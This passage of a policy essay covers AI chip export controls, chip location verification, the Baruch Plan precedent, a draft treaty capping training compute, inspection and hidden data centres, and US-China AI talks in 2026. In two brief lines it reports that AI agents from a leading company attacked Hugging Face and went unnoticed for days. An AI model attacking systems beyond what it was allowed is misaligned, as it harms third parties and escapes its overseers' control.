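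Nvidia says it complied with the export controls and is strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed the smuggling on a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Both claims can be true because Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build servers, which may sell them to a distributor, who sells them to a data centre. Under most of these rules, a seller is liable for what it knew or deliberately ignored, so a chip can reach China without Nvidia having broken the law.

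Senators from both parties doubted that Nvidia had tried hard enough to find out. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had allowed it, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The committee also examined Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese agent. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

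The hearing exposed a weakness in end-user checks. The government relies on sellers to investigate their customers, but a seller loses money when it finds a reason to refuse one. The bureau has few people to do its own checks. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

### Chips that report their location

Officials would depend less on sellers if they could verify a chip's location themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into controlled chips. In the best-known method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number,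 the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China.

A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because the network may be busy. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so officials would have to treat a missing answer as a reason to inspect the data centre. Location checks would help against smuggling but not against rented access, because a customer in China may be renting a chip that is where it should be.

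Nvidia has built location-tracking software that customers can choose to install, but it opposes any "kill switch" that would let someone disable a chip remotely, because hackers could use it too. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Compulsory tracking would give Beijing another reason to keep American chips out. The January rule for China does not make such tracking a condition.

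### Whether the controls help China's chipmakers

Huang has argued that the controls hurt the United States. When Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they buy from Huawei and other local makers, which gives those makers money and experience. Programmers also write software for the local chips, which makes customers less likely to return to Nvidia. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

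Defenders of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first rule. When Washington offered the H200, China limited purchases, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). James reports that by August, Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market.

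China's response to the H200 is good evidence that renewed sales would not stop its chip programme. It is weaker evidence about the past, because the 2022 cutoff may be partly why Beijing is so determined to replace American chips. The controls on chipmaking machines matter more, because they limit how many chips China can make, whereas a ban on chips creates demand for Chinese ones. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* estimated in January that 900,000 H200-class chips would be twice what China could make in 2026. This is a contractor's rough figure, but if it is anywhere near right, exports on the scale that Washington approved would have greatly increased China's computing power. For now, the machine controls seem to delay China's chipmaking, but they will delay it less as China learns to build its own equipment.

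### What a chip licence leaves undecided

The controls affect who can train and run models at scale. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The best Chinese models remain some months behind the best American ones, but chips are only one possible cause. Distillation and better training methods narrow the gap, so the size of the gap does not measure how well the controls work.

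The controls are also less precise than the thresholds suggest. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received can perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month, enough to put a model in the European Union's systemic-risk category. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips would need 1,250 two years later, and a fixed limit on chips would allow eight times as much effective computing power.

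A government cannot take back exported chips, but it loses less than when a developer publishes a model's weights, because copies of the weights last indefinitely. Chips wear out, and newer ones make them uncompetitive within a few years, so a country that stops receiving them falls behind again unless it can make its own.

The larger gap is in the oversight of buyers the government approves of. American developers need no licence to buy chips at home. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and the models that found weaknesses in cryptography came from companies that the export rules are meant to keep ahead. Even for sales to China, the January rule excludes military uses but does not require civilian buyers to disclose what kind of model they will train, how they will test it or whether they will publish the weights.

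Governments could require anyone who buys chips under an export licence to report every training run above a certain size, and could require cloud companies to report their customers' runs above that size. Sastry and colleagues warned that such controls, if badly designed, threaten privacy and concentrate power. But with these reports, a regulator would at least know which models to examine before anyone released them.

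## Proposals for international control of computing power and models

Export controls let one government decide which countries can buy advanced chips, whereas an international agreement would bind that government too. Some proposals would have countries cap the training of AI models, while others would have them build the most powerful models together or share access to them under common safety rules. The closest precedent dates from 1946, when the United States offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international body.

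### An international owner for atomic energy

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US undersecretary of state, asked a board of consultants how countries could use atomic energy without all being able to build bombs. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* bases its conclusions on the consultants' judgement that inspection alone could not work if countries ran their own uranium plants and merely promised not to make bombs. Inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for, and rival governments would have good reason to deceive them.

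They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous steps itself. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the production plants and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run reactors that the consultants considered safe, under licences and inspection. Inspection would be much easier because any mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

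President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added punishments to it. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June 1946. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message from Australia's foreign minister to his government, lists the punishable offences, which included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without its licence. None of the five great powers could use its UN Security Council veto to escape a penalty. Time reported that if other countries accepted these terms, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge step by step.

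### Who disarms first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled Washington that the Soviet plan would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its mines to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

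Soviet delegates also saw foreign ownership of mines and plants as interference in their economy, and without the veto they would have faced a Western majority. On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). But the plan also needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union still had its veto there. The council never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

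Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. An AI treaty with well-designed inspections could still fail if governments have the same doubts.

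### A treaty that caps training

The most detailed draft treaty on AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to stop the development of AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing models. The rules for new ones would depend on training compute:

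| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the treaty's authorities |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The proposed upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, used more compute than this, so repeating their training runs would be illegal under the proposal. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

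The proposed treaty would bar anyone from keeping more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That many chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. An executive council would govern it, initially made up of only the United States and China, and could admit other powers. Countries in the treaty would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to those that stayed out. They could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence and, if sanctions failed, "disrupt" the project by other means, a term that could cover sabotage or military force.

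The United States and China would both have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without restraining others, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Like chip export controls, the treaty could take effect without anyone understanding how a particular model works. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping it in place until researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and agree on which methods work.

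The draft is also a year old, and it was meant to take effect before anyone had trained a very dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that once such a model exists, governments must control its use as well as new training, which would be more intrusive. By December 2026 the leading companies had models that could find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and a cap on training would leave those models running. Negotiators today would therefore need rules for existing weights from the start.

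### What a cap means in chips

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips and the speed of each. An H100 chip can do roughly 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 2,900 therefore does about 1.16×10¹⁸ operations a second and reaches 10²⁵ in 8.6 million seconds, or about 100 days.

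| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 290 | 1 day | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 2,900 | 2.4 hours | 10 days | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half. Someone with 16 chips would still need years to reach the prohibited level, which is why the draft does not subject such small clusters to monitoring. But the same person could pass the lower threshold in less than three weeks. The treaty would require approval for that run, but inspectors would not be monitoring the cluster to detect it.

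A country with 100,000 chips in a monitored data centre could expel the inspectors, pass the upper limit the same day and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Other countries would know at once but would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their factories could give a decade or more of warning, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.

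### Better algorithms wear the cap down

Better training methods weaken a cap on training compute, just as they weaken a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year, so after *t* years a run at the cap would achieve what once took 3ᵗ times as much compute. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. After four years, it would achieve what takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is well above the European threshold.

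The council would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous value every year to keep the same level of ability out of reach. The upper limit would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and the 16-chip limit would fall to a single chip in two and a half. The treaty would soon have to cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They therefore propose restricting research that makes training more efficient.

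Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 research, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold. AI now does more of the leading companies' research than it did in 2024, so the yearly rate of progress may be higher than the estimate. Atomic energy was easier to control in this respect, because a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium however good its designers become.

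### Finding chips and checking their use

Inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones and check what people do with them. New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections.

Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored chips, mainly to tell whether they were training models or running finished ones. One clue is network traffic, because chips exchange far more data in training than when they run separate copies of a finished model. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a more precise check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would hand over a record of the training run. Inspectors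 would compare the two and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched.

Random checks can be very effective on chips that inspectors know about. Suppose inspectors examine a random 1% of all registered chips and can detect a forbidden run from any chip used in it. A run on 290 registered chips would go undetected with probability 0.99²⁹⁰, or about 5%. A run on unregistered chips would go undetected unless somebody found the building that housed them.

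Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Approved training runs would use only listed methods, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had broken the research ban. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

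### How small a hidden data centre could be

A violator with 290 H100s could reach the prohibited level in about 100 days. The chips would need 36 servers, which fit in one large room. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the room would draw about 400 kilowatts, as much as 330 American homes. An ordinary factory could hide the room from satellites and its power use from electricity companies. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 would fill more than 480 such rooms.

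A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take 290,000 chips and about 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Inspectors could therefore detect a run at the scale of the largest companies far more reliably than one just above the treaty's limit.

At present, a secret training run just above the limit would also achieve little, because it would probably produce a weaker model than those anyone can download. Such runs would become more dangerous as training methods improved, so the treaty depends heavily on its research restrictions, which are the hardest part for inspectors to check.

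Nuclear inspectors have missed hidden work on a much larger scale. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but did not detect its secret uranium enrichment programme. Governments later agreed on wider inspection powers, but each country had to accept them separately.

### A joint laboratory

Countries could train frontier models jointly instead of stopping frontier training. A popular template is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which twelve countries founded in 1954 because none of them could easily afford the machines alone. Members pay according to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results public. The funding and voting rules would suit an AI laboratory, but the openness rule would not, since countries would lose control of a dangerous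 model if its weights were published.

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites from 1964, is a closer match. The United States had the best technology and initially held 61% of the organisation through a private company, Comsat. Members voted in proportion to their investment. From 1973 the rules capped any member's share of the vote at 40%, and members had to consult Intelsat before setting up rival international systems that might harm it financially. Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, recommended Intelsat in 2025 as a model for developing advanced AI. Intelsat shows that a leading country will share control if it gets money and markets in return and keeps the largest vote.

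*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI* (2025) describes a version for the United States and its allies, in which a public-private partnership would carry out frontier training runs. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor national regulation, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The paper argues that such a project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than one run by a technology company or a single state. That seems plausible for the members, but China would probably see an American-led laboratory as a rival and speed up its own work.

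A joint laboratory reduces competition only if its members give up their competing projects, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for atomic energy; otherwise it adds one more developer. Its scientists would face less commercial pressure to release their models, but a thief could steal the members' best model by breaking into a single organisation.

### Chips in exchange for safety rules

President Eisenhower tried a more modest approach to atomic energy after the Baruch Plan failed. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, he offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and the IAEA followed in 1957. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a similar bargain for AI, led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would make three commitments:

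1. They would regulate frontier AI at home to protect public safety and international security.
2. They would share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.
3. They would stop non-members from undercutting these rules, for example by controlling exports of chips.

This would give smaller countries a reason to accept safety rules they had little part in writing. It would also be easier to start than a global treaty, since the allies already control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. But if China stayed outside and had enough chips of its own, it could still train any model it wanted.

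Eisenhower's bargain also had a serious flaw, because countries that received nuclear technology could break their promises about how they would use it. Canada gave India a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India promised to use it peacefully. India then used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. A country could break a promise about imported chips even more easily, because the chips that run a hospital's software can also train a model. It would be safer to share access to hosted models first, since a supplier can withdraw that access quickly, and to send chips only to data centres that inspectors can visit.

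### Which countries get the best models

In 2026 American companies and the US government decided which foreigners could use the most capable American models. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), an Indian analysis, connects the export order against Anthropic with the restricted release of GPT-5.6. Reddy concludes that government control over access makes countries more worried about their "AI sovereignty", their ability to use AI without depending on a foreign power.

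Countries can get AI in several ways, and these differ most in who can take it away.

| What a country gets | Who can take it away | What the country can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | The developer or its government, within hours | Use the model as the developer permits |
| Chips in a data centre at home | Nobody can easily recall the chips, but exporters can stop supplying more | Train and run its own models |
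| A share in a joint laboratory | The other members, under the voting rules | Little without the others |
| An open-weight model | Nobody | Run and retrain it, given enough chips |

American experts disagree about how much AI technology to share with other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced technology within a small group of allies, including the four other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends offering partners useful AI applications so that they have less need for their own frontier computing. It supports secure data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking the United States in computing power.

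The US government has also been recruiting partners. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January, despite having no diplomatic relations. China has competed by offering free open-weight models, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The free models weaken any deal the US offers, because a country that dislikes the safety rules attached to an American model can use a Chinese one that is some months behind, without enforceable conditions.

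Middle powers (countries with advanced economies but no leading AI developer) mostly want computing power of their own or a say in how others allocate it. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to CERN. Others have suggested copying Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments built up together to compete with American companies. Such projects would still rely mostly on American-designed chips, at least at first.

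Some middle powers have leverage through the chip supply chain, beyond what their own AI models give them. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Together, the two countries could demand access to frontier models, or votes on a body like the draft treaty's council, in return for enforcing export controls. Each would risk American retaliation if it acted alone.

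### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI safety, but not about limits on training. They held their first AI dialogue under the present US administration in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue with another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

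Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways of testing models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Those details matter because a warning may already be late when it reaches a government. OpenAI itself took days to discover that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

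When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI the same day in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

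The next day, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says the agreement covers "any military decisions" and later says it covers major military operations. The second version would leave many smaller attacks to machines. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding appears to go further, but neither side has described a way to check compliance. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

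### The United Nations process

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue for governments and others. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is also the main argument for a precautionary cap, though the panel assesses evidence and does not set limits. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the panel needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy to be useful.

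The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July. Its chairs reported that governments still disagreed on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They are to seek "common understandings" on priorities before a wider UN review of digital policy that September, but their task does not include a binding limit on training.

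Some of the demands made at the UN in September were more ambitious. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology chief executives urged the UN to act. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. The UN includes nearly every country, which gives smaller ones a voice. But it has no power over chips or data centres, and the Security Council could not impose a cap on the United States or China because either could veto it.

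### Enforcement, power and lost benefits

Baruch's question of how to punish violators remains difficult. If the draft treaty's council began with only the United States and China, neither could outvote the other. Either could threaten to leave and resume training, and the other could not safely attack its data centres because both countries have nuclear weapons. Enforcement would therefore be much stronger against small countries than against the two most likely to build superintelligence.

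Supporters can reply that arms control between great powers has always depended on each side's interest in keeping the agreement. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control agreements while competing for nuclear dominance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country for 13 years. These examples show that rivals can agree, but the inspectors were looking for missiles too large to leave the plant unnoticed. A better training method would be harder to detect because it can be copied onto a memory stick.

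Another objection is that the treaty would give too much power to a few governments. Two countries would make rules for everyone, and officials would track researchers and inspect private computers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligent system. They suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly near. Governments would gain the surveillance powers immediately, and they could keep and misuse them even if the danger proved distant.

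A long halt would also lead to more deaths if more capable general models would have found cures sooner. Scher and colleagues would allow specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, and continued use of existing models, which would preserve some of the benefits but not those of better general models. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. Even if the risk is that high, the case for a treaty depends on how much of it the treaty would remove, and a treaty might collapse or miss a secret project.

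Scher and colleagues recognise that governments are not ready to accept the full treaty, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Countries could agree now to report large training runs and serious incidents to one another without accepting a cap. They would give up few benefits by doing so, and inspectors would get some practice before anyone had to rely on them.
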